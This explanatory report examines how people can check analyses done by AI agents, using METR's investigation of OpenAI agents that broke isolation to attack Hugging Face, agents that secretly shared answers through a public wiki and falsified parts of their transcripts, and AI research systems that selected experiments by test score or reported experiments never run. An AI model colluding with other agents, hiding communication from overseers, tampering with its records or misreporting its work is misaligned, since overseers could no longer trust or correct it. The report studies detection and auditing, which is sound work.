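These studies measured different things. The SQL comparison measured the accuracy of the language model, not how well users understood the queries. The HACHI team recorded what reviewers caught and how the prediction model performed afterwards, but had no comparison group that did the same work without the visible steps, so some of the improvement may have come simply from several specialists spending hours on the problem. Sivaraman and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say the benefit is still difficult to measure, partly because open-ended analyses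 have no agreed right answer.

A step-by-step interface could also fail if each step opens with the agent's recommendation. In the farming task, the agent stated its preference before the participant took a side on 77% of the decisions. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. The trial gives some reason to think that asking first would help, but it might not be enough. The agent's preference shifted the outcome by 53 points among participants who had already taken a side, compared with 72 points overall. But people who start with a view may be harder to persuade for other reasons, so a fairer test would randomly assign some participants to an agent that asks for their view first and see whether the 72-point shift shrinks.

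## What happens when there is too much data for people to read?

The experts in the farming trial would have needed only an afternoon to read everything their agent did. Some investigations involve more material than anyone could read in years, so agents have to do most of the reading. People then depend on agents both to tell them what the data contain and to analyse the data.

The best-documented case is from the summer of 2026. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI working out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026)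 reports their findings and describes at length what went wrong during the investigation.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of one agent. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They also had over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. If the average transcript was only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute, full time, would need more than 30 years to read all the transcripts. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports that Hugging Face had a smaller record, of 17,600 actions, and also found it impractical to reconstruct them by hand.

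### A thousand pages about the transcripts

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main tool was a classifier sweep, in which the model searched every transcript, section by section, for one kind of behaviour, such as an agent considering whether to alert a human. For each section, it listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, looked at some of the transcripts themselves, and reported how common the behaviour was, with the most notable examples.

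The investigators ran 12 of these sweeps over the full set, along with many smaller analyses. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. By the last visit, OpenAI was letting the team process up to 400 million tokens a minute.

Delegating the analysis to agents left people with much less to read, but the agents still produced well over a thousand pages, more than three people could read properly in six days. For three of the 12 sweeps, they didn't have time to read and use much of the final analysis.

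Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, did most of the transcript analysis. In a post on X, he semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI to work out what had happened. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output.) He found that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

### The errors they caught

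Some of the errors were simple. While making an early draft of a figure, an agent missed a large amount of data, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another agent reported several differences between two sets of transcripts, but the differences turned out not to exist. A third searched the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims proved unfounded when the investigators looked into them, although it did find some real conflicts between agents.

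A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it suggested that the write-up may have made the behaviour sound *too* concerning, partly because other agents had approved the submission.

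A summary like this can mislead even if every statement in it is true, so checking the statements one by one may not help. Collecting more summaries from the same model doesn't help much either if they all share the same bias. METR worries that the examples it received made the agents' reasoning look more innocent, and their teamwork more impressive, than they really were.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Another developer's model could have reread a sample of the transcripts as a useful check on both problems, though models from different developers may share some habits.

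METR believes that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of these errors. It also says that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. Both claims seem right. People could have read only a tiny part of the material in six days.

### Why checking was hard

The owner of the online shop could check a claim about staff accounts by counting ten rows. In this investigation, however, a typical message was a string of abbreviations, task numbers and agents' names that made little sense unless the reader knew what its author had been working on and had just read. Checking a single anecdote could mean reconstructing that context from a very long transcript. The analysis agents' reports were also often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings.

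Greenblatt says the team checked the most important claims by hand. It also tried to get the agents to set out their arguments, with evidence, clearly enough for a person to judge. Arguments presented this way take less work to check, because the reader can go straight to the cited entries. Checking those entries can expose a bad inference, but it won't reveal evidence that the agent left out.

Spot checks have the same weakness when an agent chooses the spots. The investigators mostly read passages that an analysis agent had picked out. For example, the sweep for agents that considered alerting humans returned ten hits, but only three to six were real. Reading those ten passages is enough to find the false alarms, but it doesn't show how many real cases the sweep missed.

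Missed cases are hard to find when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,300 transcripts contain some behaviour and a sweep finds ten of them. Anyone who reads those ten will conclude that the sweep works perfectly. If they also read 30 random transcripts from the rest, they have only about a one in five chance of finding any of the ten it missed.

Random samples are much better at answering questions about the data as a whole. To find out how complete its transcripts were, METR drew 100 random messages and had an agent search for the exact action that had written each one. The agent found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the probable author but not the action. METR concluded that the agents in its dataset had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity, since many had gaps. (A sample of 100 leaves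 some uncertainty. If 99 messages have a known author, the true share could still be about 95%.)

An agent did this search as well, but its successes were easy to verify because it had to point to the specific action that wrote a specific message. When it found no such action, the result was less reliable. In an earlier version of the test, with fewer transcripts, it traced three of 15 messages about the attack to their source. OpenAI searched in more detail and traced six.

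The investigators also tested their timeline. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so a script found places where an agent had seen the real time and estimated the times in between. To test these estimates, the investigators hid some of the known times and estimated them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. The test was easy because the known times tended to be close together, yet the worst estimate was still about nine hours off. The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The times read from the transcripts were accurate to within seconds, and the estimated times to within a few minutes.

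Other results had weaker support. To sort messages by type, the investigators used text-matching rules that agents had mostly written, and they checked samples of the output but not every rule. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then assigned messages to projects. The team did this at the last minute and never checked exactly what context the model had received. The model was also very unreliable at telling two of the broad categories apart, so the investigators merged them. This made the chart less detailed than planned but avoided showing a distinction the data couldn't support.

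Some numbers also depended on definitions. A strict classifier found that at least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in altering their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scoring. The choice of definition is an analytic choice like those in the soccer and immigration studies.

### How a fuller dataset changed the story

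The most serious problem in the first two visits was missing data, which better analysis could not have fixed.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Too uncertain about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Knew the main types of message, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Could follow the large projects and see who had organised them |

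OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, which favoured agents involved in the break-in over those working on other projects. When the investigators traced random messages to their authors during the second visit, they found that most of the authors weren't in the dataset. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board.

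The new transcripts changed the account a great deal. They showed that one agent had directed a large part of the work by giving out hundreds of assignments. The investigators had seen part of its name before but had taken it for a phase of a project. They could now also see how the projects fitted together. Greenblatt says the team only reached a decent understanding of many of these things on the last day of the last visit. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so even a complete trace needs an integrity check before anyone relies on it.

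After the first visit, METR had been willing to publish a report based on the smaller dataset, as long as it could describe the limitations. That report could have been accurate about the 285 transcripts and still have missed much of what happened. Rereading them would not have shown an agent what the other thousand contained. The investigators found the gap because they had two separate records of the same events, the messages and the transcripts, and could check one against the other. Comparing a table's row count with an independent figure is a simpler version of the same check.

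Greenblatt thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than better AI is helping people to understand them. He has closer experience of the problem than almost anyone, but he bases this judgement largely on one short investigation. The same three people would probably have got further in six days if they had had a complete dataset from the start.

### What outsiders can check

The transcripts remain at OpenAI, so readers can't repeat the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where the report notes otherwise. It stands by its claims, but acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions.

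The methodology appendix is therefore especially valuable, because it lists the sweeps whose results the team had little time to read, the rules that nobody inspected in detail, and the checks behind the timeline. Readers can use it to see that the estimate of completeness deserves more trust than the chart of projects. They could not have learned this from a general statement that AI had assisted with the analysis.

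A second investigation, published in September 2026, was much more open. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found that OpenAI agents were using a dormant German wiki to share answers to timed tasks. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, notes that the four published their data and an appendix on how they found the wiki. According to the appendix, they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website to search, and its suggestions included early wikis.

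This disclosure shows where a mistake by the AI could have done damage. A bad suggestion from Kimi would have wasted the researchers' time or led them to overlook a site, but it couldn't have put a false statement about the wiki into their report. GPT-5.6 Sol had a far riskier role in the Hugging Face investigation because it summarised evidence that the investigators often couldn't read themselves.

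Publishing the data also let other people extend the investigation. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, ran his own AI agent on the data and found sites that the report hadn't mentioned. Five days after publication, Fortune (2026) reported 12 additional websites.

### How much can an agent find by itself?

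*How good are slop-vestigators?* uses the wiki data to test agents as investigators. In its benchmark, MessageBoardAuditBench, an agent receives the wiki's logs and has to work out what happened and why. The benchmark's creators took 40 findings from the human report and dropped two that the logs couldn't support. They also removed the original researchers' labels from the data because the labels would have given away key information.

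The prompt contained no information about the incident. Each agent had 10 minutes, 30 minutes or two hours to write a report of 2,500 to 3,000 words, without web access or subagents. The creators tested 12 models, with three runs for each time limit.

Claude Fable 5.1 graded how well each report covered each of the 38 findings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The creators converted a grade of $g$ into a credit of

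$$\max(2g - 1,\ 0)$$

so a finding with a grade of 0.8 earned 0.6, and one with a grade of 0.5 or less earned nothing. The average credit made up 70% of the final score. The other 30% was a grade for how well the report's opening summary conveyed the overall story.

Claude Opus 5 had the best average score, 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%. Opus 5 switched to the older Opus 4.8 partway through all three of its two-hour runs, so its score partly reflects that model's work. An agent can score 50% without missing half the findings. For example, it would score 50% with a grade of 0.75 for every finding, which converts to a credit of 0.5, and a grade of 0.5 for its summary.

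More time usually led to better reports. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with 10 minutes, 38.8% with 30 minutes and 48.6% with two hours. But GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 did worse with two hours than with 30 minutes.

The creators checked the grader in two ways. For coverage, they scored a report by hand and agreed with Fable to within 0.1 in 26 of 30 cases. However, they produced their scores by adjusting Fable's where they disagreed, so this is weak evidence of how often they would have agreed independently. For summaries, they graded 36 reports before seeing Fable's scores. When they clearly preferred one summary to another, Fable agreed 91% of the time. The summary grade is therefore better supported than the coverage grade, but it counts for only 30% of the score.

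The coverage score also gives credit only for findings in the human report, so an agent would get nothing for a true finding that the human researchers had missed. The later discoveries show that there were more to find. As described, the score also has no penalty for false claims, so an agent might invent differences between datasets without losing points.

One reader questioned the word limit, since the human report runs to roughly 9,000 to 11,000 words. The limit was partly an accident, because the agent that the creators asked to count the words of prose in the human report stopped partway through. When they later asked some of the models for 5,000 words, GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points and no other model's rose by more than three, so the limit explains only a small part of the missing half. A short report also tests whether an agent can tell which findings matter,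 which the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation did badly.

Another reader raised a more serious objection, that the benchmark tests reconstruction more than investigation. The agents get a fixed set of logs that the creators have confirmed is sufficient. In the Hugging Face case, much of the difficulty was in noticing that data were missing, asking for more and deciding how far to trust the records. The creators accept that the benchmark doesn't test these skills. From their own use of coding agents, they guess that models aren't very good at asking for more information. If so, an agent would probably do worse than 51.5% in an investigation where it had to find out what was missing.

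### Would a model cover for its own developer?

The benchmark is also relevant to the worry about using GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an incident it had taken part in. OpenAI's models often recognised that a group of AI agents had been using the wiki, but were much less likely than other models to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company.

To see whether the models were protecting OpenAI, the creators made a second version of the logs, replacing "OpenAI" and "GPT" with "Anthropic" and "Claude" and changing the network addresses to match. On average, OpenAI's models did about as badly on this version, and the creators found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own developer. However, GPT-5.6 Sol made the connection somewhat more often when the evidence pointed to Anthropic (24% compared with 15%). One reader suggested the models might have recognised their own writing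 style despite the changed names. The creators thought this unlikely and put the chance of a cover-up at around 5%.

The blind spot is a problem whatever its cause, because several OpenAI models could examine the same logs, reach the same conclusion and all fail to raise the question of who had been running the agents. This is another reason to use models from more than one developer, and for people to write down the main possible explanations before they read the models' analyses.

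Agents may be more useful for answering narrower questions. The benchmark's creators expect that models would do well if asked whether a specific claim was true, though they haven't tested this. The Hugging Face investigation offers some evidence for this, since two of its best-supported results came from asking which action had written a particular message and when a particular action had happened. A person could check both answers without reading the whole transcript.

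## Do logs and code let a checker find what the report hides?

The investigators at OpenAI could open the transcripts, but someone who reads an AI-written paper usually gets only the finished text, perhaps with a tidy script. One proposed remedy is to release everything, including the full logs and all the code. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested how much this would help by having an AI auditor look for four kinds of methodological problem in research done by AI systems. With only the finished papers, the auditor did about as well as chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time in the paper's September 2025 version and 81.5% in the version published in October 2026.

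### A research problem that no model had seen

Luo and colleagues examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that a manuscript by The AI Scientist passed the first round of peer review for a conference workshop.

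The test needed a problem that was new to the language models inside these systems. On a public dataset, a good score could come from memory, and a system might choose a dataset because it is famous rather than easy. So the researchers invented a task called symbolic pattern reasoning. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its label is "accept" or "reject". One rule might accept a row only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red. The systems had to develop a method for predicting the labels, test it and write a paper about it. Because the researchers controlled the rules, the difficulty and the errors in the labels, they knew what an honest result should look like.

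The researchers tested whether the systems would choose easy datasets to test their own methods. They offered the systems 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, with meaningless names and in random order, and asked them to choose four. Each dataset was listed with the best score so far, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets in the list in 82% of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest level, compared with 18% when the researchers left out the scores.

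To detect peeking at the test data, researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. No method can predict random flips, so accuracy without peeking should be at most about 80% or 70%. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 peeked, but a few runs still beat the limit, and The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three of its 20 runs. It had used a small sample of the supplied data or generated new data, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two runs and disclosed it in neither paper. The reason stated in its logs for generating new data was faster training or prototyping.

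The researchers also provided two equally valid measures of accuracy and added label errors that lowered one much more than the other. They found no sign that the systems picked the measure with the higher score, but the choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed one particular measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether its score was the higher or the lower of the two. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 40% of runs and used other measures instead.

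The most serious problem was how the systems chose which experiment to take forward. They should have used training and validation scores to choose, and left the test scores for the end. Luo and colleagues gave each system sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst by training and validation scores. They then reversed only the test scores, which should not have affected the choice.

| System | Test scores | Chose the best experiment | Chose the worst experiment |
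|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Original | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory | Reversed | 43.5% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Original | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Reversed | 31.5% | 49% |

Both systems were therefore choosing partly by test score. This inflates the reported result, just as the best of 20 models that guess at random appears to beat chance. The software has a design fault that shows the test scores to the component making the choice. Developers could fix this fairly easily, but a reader of the paper would have no way to notice it.

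### The same auditor with and without the logs

For each of the four problems, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects, half with the problem and half without. When a problem was rare or absent, they added it by altering the code and the logs. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received rules for spotting one problem and answered yes or no.

In the 2025 version, access to the logs and code raised the auditor's accuracy from 51% to 74% and its F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. In the published version, accuracy rose from 53.7% to 81.5% and F1 from 0.42 to 0.81. Half of the projects were faulty, so the 51% accuracy the auditor achieved with only the papers was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

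The F1 score, which also appeared in the student-dropout example, is calculated from precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of faulty projects flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With logs and code, the auditor in the 2025 version flagged about 78 of every 100 faulty projects and 30 of every 100 sound ones. Its precision was 72%, since 78 of the 108 flagged projects were faulty, and its recall was 78%. The resulting F1 of 0.75 is only modestly higher than the 0.67 an auditor would score by flagging every project.

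The benefit varied by problem:

| Problem | Caught, paper only | False alarms, paper only | Caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |

Detection of leakage improved the most, as expected, since the code shows which data went into training. The auditor still missed a third of the cases of selection by test score, even though the logs recorded the experiments the paper left out. It also objected to 42% of sound dataset choices. Whether a dataset suits a research question is partly a matter of judgement, so a fuller log may not settle it.

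Suppose a journal used an auditor with these error rates on 1,000 submissions, 100 of which had a particular problem. The auditor would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. If 800 of the 1,000 had the problem, it would clear about 314 submissions, and more than half of those would have the problem. An editor could use the auditor to decide where to look first, but shouldn't accept or reject a paper on its result alone.

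The auditor's job was also easier because it knew which problem to look for. The planted examples may also differ from natural ones because the researchers edited the logs to match the altered code.

### Do the results hold for newer systems?

The two research systems and the auditor are from 2025, but *DiscoveryAgent* reports a similar test with newer models and found an even larger benefit from logs. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three AI systems' final reports on classifying stars and altered half of them, for example by inflating a number or deleting a caveat. GPT-5.6 Sol then had to find the altered claims. Its F1 score was 0.965 when it had the DiscoveryAgent system's logs, and between 0.14 and 0.32 across the three systems when it had only the reports.

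This task was easier than the one Luo and colleagues set. Each altered claim conflicted with something in the logs, so the auditor had to find the conflict but didn't have to judge whether the method was sound. The high score is good evidence that current models can check a report against a record of the work, but weaker evidence that they can tell whether the work was good.

How well auditors did also depended on how a system organised its logs. They did worse with the logs of the other two systems, especially when the auditor was a smaller model. In one case, the correct value was in a notebook's output but not in the main results table, and only five of nine auditors noticed that the report gave a different value. In another, all three auditors missed that a warning about reused validation data had been deleted, because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments. DiscoveryAgent's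 developers ran the comparison, which is a reason for some caution about the size of their system's lead.

An audit agent found that an earlier run had downloaded the held-out test data despite instructions not to, and identified the round in which it happened. The developers restored the state saved before that round, tightened the restrictions and reran the work from there.

In one study, eight machine-learning researchers had an hour to find errors in a paper that contained 36 planted ones. Four had the paper and code but no AI tools, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The other four also had the logs and an audit agent, and found an average of 3.5 each, still only about a tenth of the total. Because this second group had both the logs and AI help, the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

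Newer research agents still produce papers that don't match their logs. *Into the Unknown*, the October 2026 benchmark of nine agents, found that some papers described experiments that never took place. EconoTimes reports that GPT-6 Astra passed the integrity review in 11 of 15 attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol in six and Claude Opus 5.5 in four. The other six agents never passed.

### What a full release leaves out

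Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require and audit complete logs and code for research that AI systems carry out autonomously. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, notes that journals currently ask authors to disclose that they used AI, but not which choices it shaped. The evidence supports the stricter requirement, and meeting it would take authors little effort, since the software has usually stored the logs already.

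Few people would read the logs, though. A journal reviewer has even less time for them than METR's investigators had for their transcripts. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) write in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that researchers still lack a standard way to analyse such logs.

A complete and accurate log can also record poor work. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that faithfully records a biased benchmark. It suggests having people review the same papers with and without well-organised logs, and measuring how quickly they find unsupported claims and how often they agree about what went wrong. Such a study would be more useful to journals than another test of AI auditors.

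The model's written reasoning may leave out what drove its answer, so checkers need to be especially careful about treating it as an explanation of each choice. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a misleading hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned the hint less than 20% of the time when they had relied on it.

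*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes how this can happen. In faithful reasoning, the question affects the reasoning, and the reasoning determines the answer. But the question can also affect the answer directly, with reasoning that fits the answer but doesn't determine it. The text may look the same either way, so researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

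The text is more trustworthy for some models than for others. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared the reasoning of 12 openly available models with the answers shown to users, in 10,506 cases where the model gave a wrong answer that a hint had suggested. The two diverged in 55% of cases overall, ranging from 20% for Qwen3.5-27B to 95% for Step-3.5-Flash. Some models may have chosen the wrong answer without relying on the hint. In its review of earlier research, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, but that a model can appear faithful and still omit key factors.

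These experiments mostly used exam-style questions, so they can't show how often an agent misstates its reasons during a data analysis. But they suggest that a log is better evidence of what an agent did than of why. In the web-page example, the stored commands and outputs prove that the agent tried a 7-day window. If the agent had written that 14 days gives slow buyers time to return, that wouldn't prove it chose 14 days for this reason. A better test would be to swap the results for the two windows, run the agent again from that point and see whether it chooses 7 days. Luo and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the test scores, and they didn't need to trust either system's explanation.

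Users of commercial platforms can't release everything that shaped a run, because they can't see it all. *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* (Moore, 2026) distinguishes auditing what an agent produced from understanding how the system works. Anthropic's Claude Science, for example, keeps an auditable history of its outputs. But users typically can't inspect the system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), the rules that decide which model handles a request, or the exact settings of the agents that review the work. The company can change any of these, so another laboratory might not be able to repeat the process six months later.

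This hardly matters for checking a particular number, since the data and code are enough to recalculate it. It matters more for understanding why the agent preferred one method to another, as the hidden system prompt in the farming trial showed. Moore recommends open software and locally run models for work where transparency matters most, and commercial models where their abilities justify depending on them. With open software and a local model, a laboratory could freeze and document its whole setup, although the model itself would still be hard to interpret. Moore doesn't measure how often hidden changes alter a result, so the size of the problem is unknown.

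### Can AI reviewers do the reading?

AI reviewers may be able to handle logs that are too long for people. Jessica points out in *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* that most human reviewers have little incentive to look beyond the text of a paper. AI reviewers could check thousands of papers to see whether the code reproduces the results, the claims match the evidence, and the findings survive small changes in method. Jessica expects them to find many problems that people missed, and most of those problems to be real.

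*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents ran their own journal and handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. Referees that read only the text were poor at telling good papers from bad. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they didn't distinguish a hidden weakness from a disclosed one and raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation openly.

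Running the code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The criticisms that the referees had rated major overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and those rated minor did so in 24 of 120, so the ratings were only a rough guide to which criticisms mattered.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* measured GPT-5.6 Terra's false alarms as well as its successes. The model read each item several times, and an item counted as flagged if the model reported a serious fault in any reading.

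| What the AI auditor checked | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One step of a scientific program, with the whole problem given as the task | 88% | 69% |
| The same code, with the single step given as the task | 73% | 36% |
| Reports with a wrong result that also appeared in the log | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Small data tables | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

A clearer description of the task roughly halved the auditor's false alarms on the same code, but the auditor also caught fewer faults. Before the change, it had sometimes objected that a single step didn't solve the whole problem. A claim that an AI reviewer catches 88% of errors therefore means little without the reviewer's false-alarm rate and exact instructions.

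The auditor was best at catching wrong results, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one report, it noticed that a value of 1,000 should have been 1. Of the 12 supposedly clean reports it flagged, eight contained real defects that the experimenter had overlooked. It raised few false alarms on the data tables but missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, which a single line of code can detect. The files were all small, so these results may not apply to a long project.

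Using several models as reviewers catches more problems but also raises more false alarms. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested AI audits against 24 problems that experts had found in a set of biology data-analysis tasks, such as a filter in the reference code that the instructions didn't mention. The best single model identified 13 of them, and five models together identified 20. But in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), even the combined reviewers found only 56.7% of planted errors. On general programming tasks in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, eight readings by one model caught 30% of the faulty programs and flagged 16% of the correct ones, while twenty readings by three models caught 48% and flagged 36%.

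An agent's assessment of its own work is a weak substitute. In *Into the Unknown*, reviewers judged 58 of 64 self-assessments too lenient.

False alarms are less of a problem if a program can test each objection before a person sees it. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) recommends this after an experiment in which an AI auditor questioned medical prediction models by feeding them invented patients. The auditor found the planted flaw in 96% of runs and almost always listed it first. But it also listed about ten problems for each flawed model and even more for each clean one, and most of these failed the researchers' checks. A program could have removed many of these false alarms, as the guest editor's scripts did for the agents' journal.

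That approach only works for objections that code can test, such as a claim that a script drops certain records. It can't establish whether dropping them was sensible. Another run could also disagree with an analysis that passes such a review, as happened with the immigration analyses, which were approved but reached opposing conclusions.

Jessica also expects that once AI checks are standard, authors will run them throughout a project, which should remove many fragile results before publication. But people might confuse what is easy to stress-test with what is worth knowing. Agents could also make the checks less informative, because an agent that can rerun a journal's checks without limit can keep changing its analysis until they pass. The editor would then also need the logs of the failed attempts.

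## How can each claim be tied to the data and code behind it?

An editor who had every log would still need to find the few lines that produced a particular number. Provenance is a record of which data, code and steps a number or claim came from, and it lets a reader go straight to those lines. Several tools now keep this record automatically. A claim with provenance is much quicker to check, but it can still be wrong. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) describes an AI system from Edison Scientific that cites code or a published paper for every statement in its reports. Outside scientists who checked a sample judged 85% of the statements about data accurate, but only 58% of the interpretations.

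### Following one number back

Suppose the online shop's report states that 9.7% of old-page users bought something. The owner could trace this number back to the raw files in four steps. The number matches a bar in the chart. The script that drew the chart divided 38 buyers by 390 users. It took those counts from a cleaned table with one row per user. The agent made that table from the three raw files by removing duplicates, converting dates, applying the 14-day window and dropping ten staff accounts.

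Any of these links can break without an error message:

| Link | How it can break |
|---|---|
| Report to chart | The agent redraws the chart but leaves the old number in the text |
| Chart to script | The agent edits the script after saving the chart |
| Script to cleaned table | A later run overwrites the table |
| Cleaned table to raw files | The agent corrects some values and doesn't save the step, or a new download replaces a raw file |

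For example, the agent might draw the chart, then try the 7-day window and save the new table under the old name. The link from the script would still open a table, but it would now show 34 buyers out of 390, or 8.7%. The usual protection is to keep every version of a file and store its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if they do. The record should also include software versions, because an update can change a default setting.

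The undisclosed script repair in the eye study was a break of this kind, and so was Cunningham's use of rounded numbers.

An agent can also report a result without calculating it from the data. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, asked agents to recalculate published results. In early versions of the experiment, agents that could see the published numbers often copied them. The researchers therefore hid the numbers and added an audit that searched the agents' code for results that had not been calculated.

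### Letting the software keep the record

Claude Science, Anthropic's research tool, stores much of this chain automatically. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) says that each figure comes with the code and software environment that produced it, a plain-language description, and the full message history. Links in the conversation point to the version of a file that existed at the time, so a newer table couldn't replace the one behind the shop's chart unnoticed.

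The record still has gaps. According to Anthropic's documentation, a few hours after a session ends the software deletes any files Claude hasn't saved to the project, so an intermediate table can be lost. Each saved output has both a reproducible script and a log of every command that ran, and Anthropic advises users to trust the log if the two disagree. Someone who receives only the script may therefore run a slightly different analysis from the original, which is a good reason to share the log as well. Anthropic doesn't say how often the script and log disagree.

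A second agent, the reviewer, compares Claude's statements with this record. According to Anthropic's *The reviewer*, it looks for problems such as a result that Claude reported without running anything, a value that contradicts its source file, a citation that doesn't support the claim, and a step of the approved plan that Claude didn't complete. The reviewer also checks whether figures match their code. Claude then either corrects the work or explains why the objection doesn't apply, and the user can read the reviewer's full reasoning.

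The reviewer doesn't re-run analyses or judge whether the method suited the question. It could confirm that the shop's 9.7% came from the cleaned table, but not that 14 days was a sensible window. Anthropic gives no figures for how many errors the reviewer catches. The DiscoveryAgent experiment suggests that current models are good at matching claims to their sources when the logs are well organised. Judging the method is harder, and Mackenzie reports in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science* that scientists praised many of the tool's features but said its reasoning needed work.

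### A program that stays with the data

Claude Science records what the agent does, while *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) proposes limiting what the model can do. In this design, the language model receives only a description of the data, such as column names, types, ranges and a few sample values. It writes a short program, which other software runs on the real data and then saves.

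They demonstrate this with a table of 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting wildlife. The user asks which five species caused the most expensive damage. The model receives a description of the table, about 300 times smaller than the table itself, and writes a program that adds up the costs for each species. Canada geese come first, with $15.4 million from 190 strikes. When next year's file arrives, the software checks that it has the two columns the program needs, then reruns the program without the model.

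This link is stronger than a log in one respect. The model never sees the table's rows, so it can't work out an answer from them without running code and then present it as a calculation. An invented total would have to be typed into the program, which is short enough to read. Reading the program also reveals the choice to count missing costs as zero. This would make a species with many unrecorded costs look cheaper than it was, and the ranking alone wouldn't show the problem.

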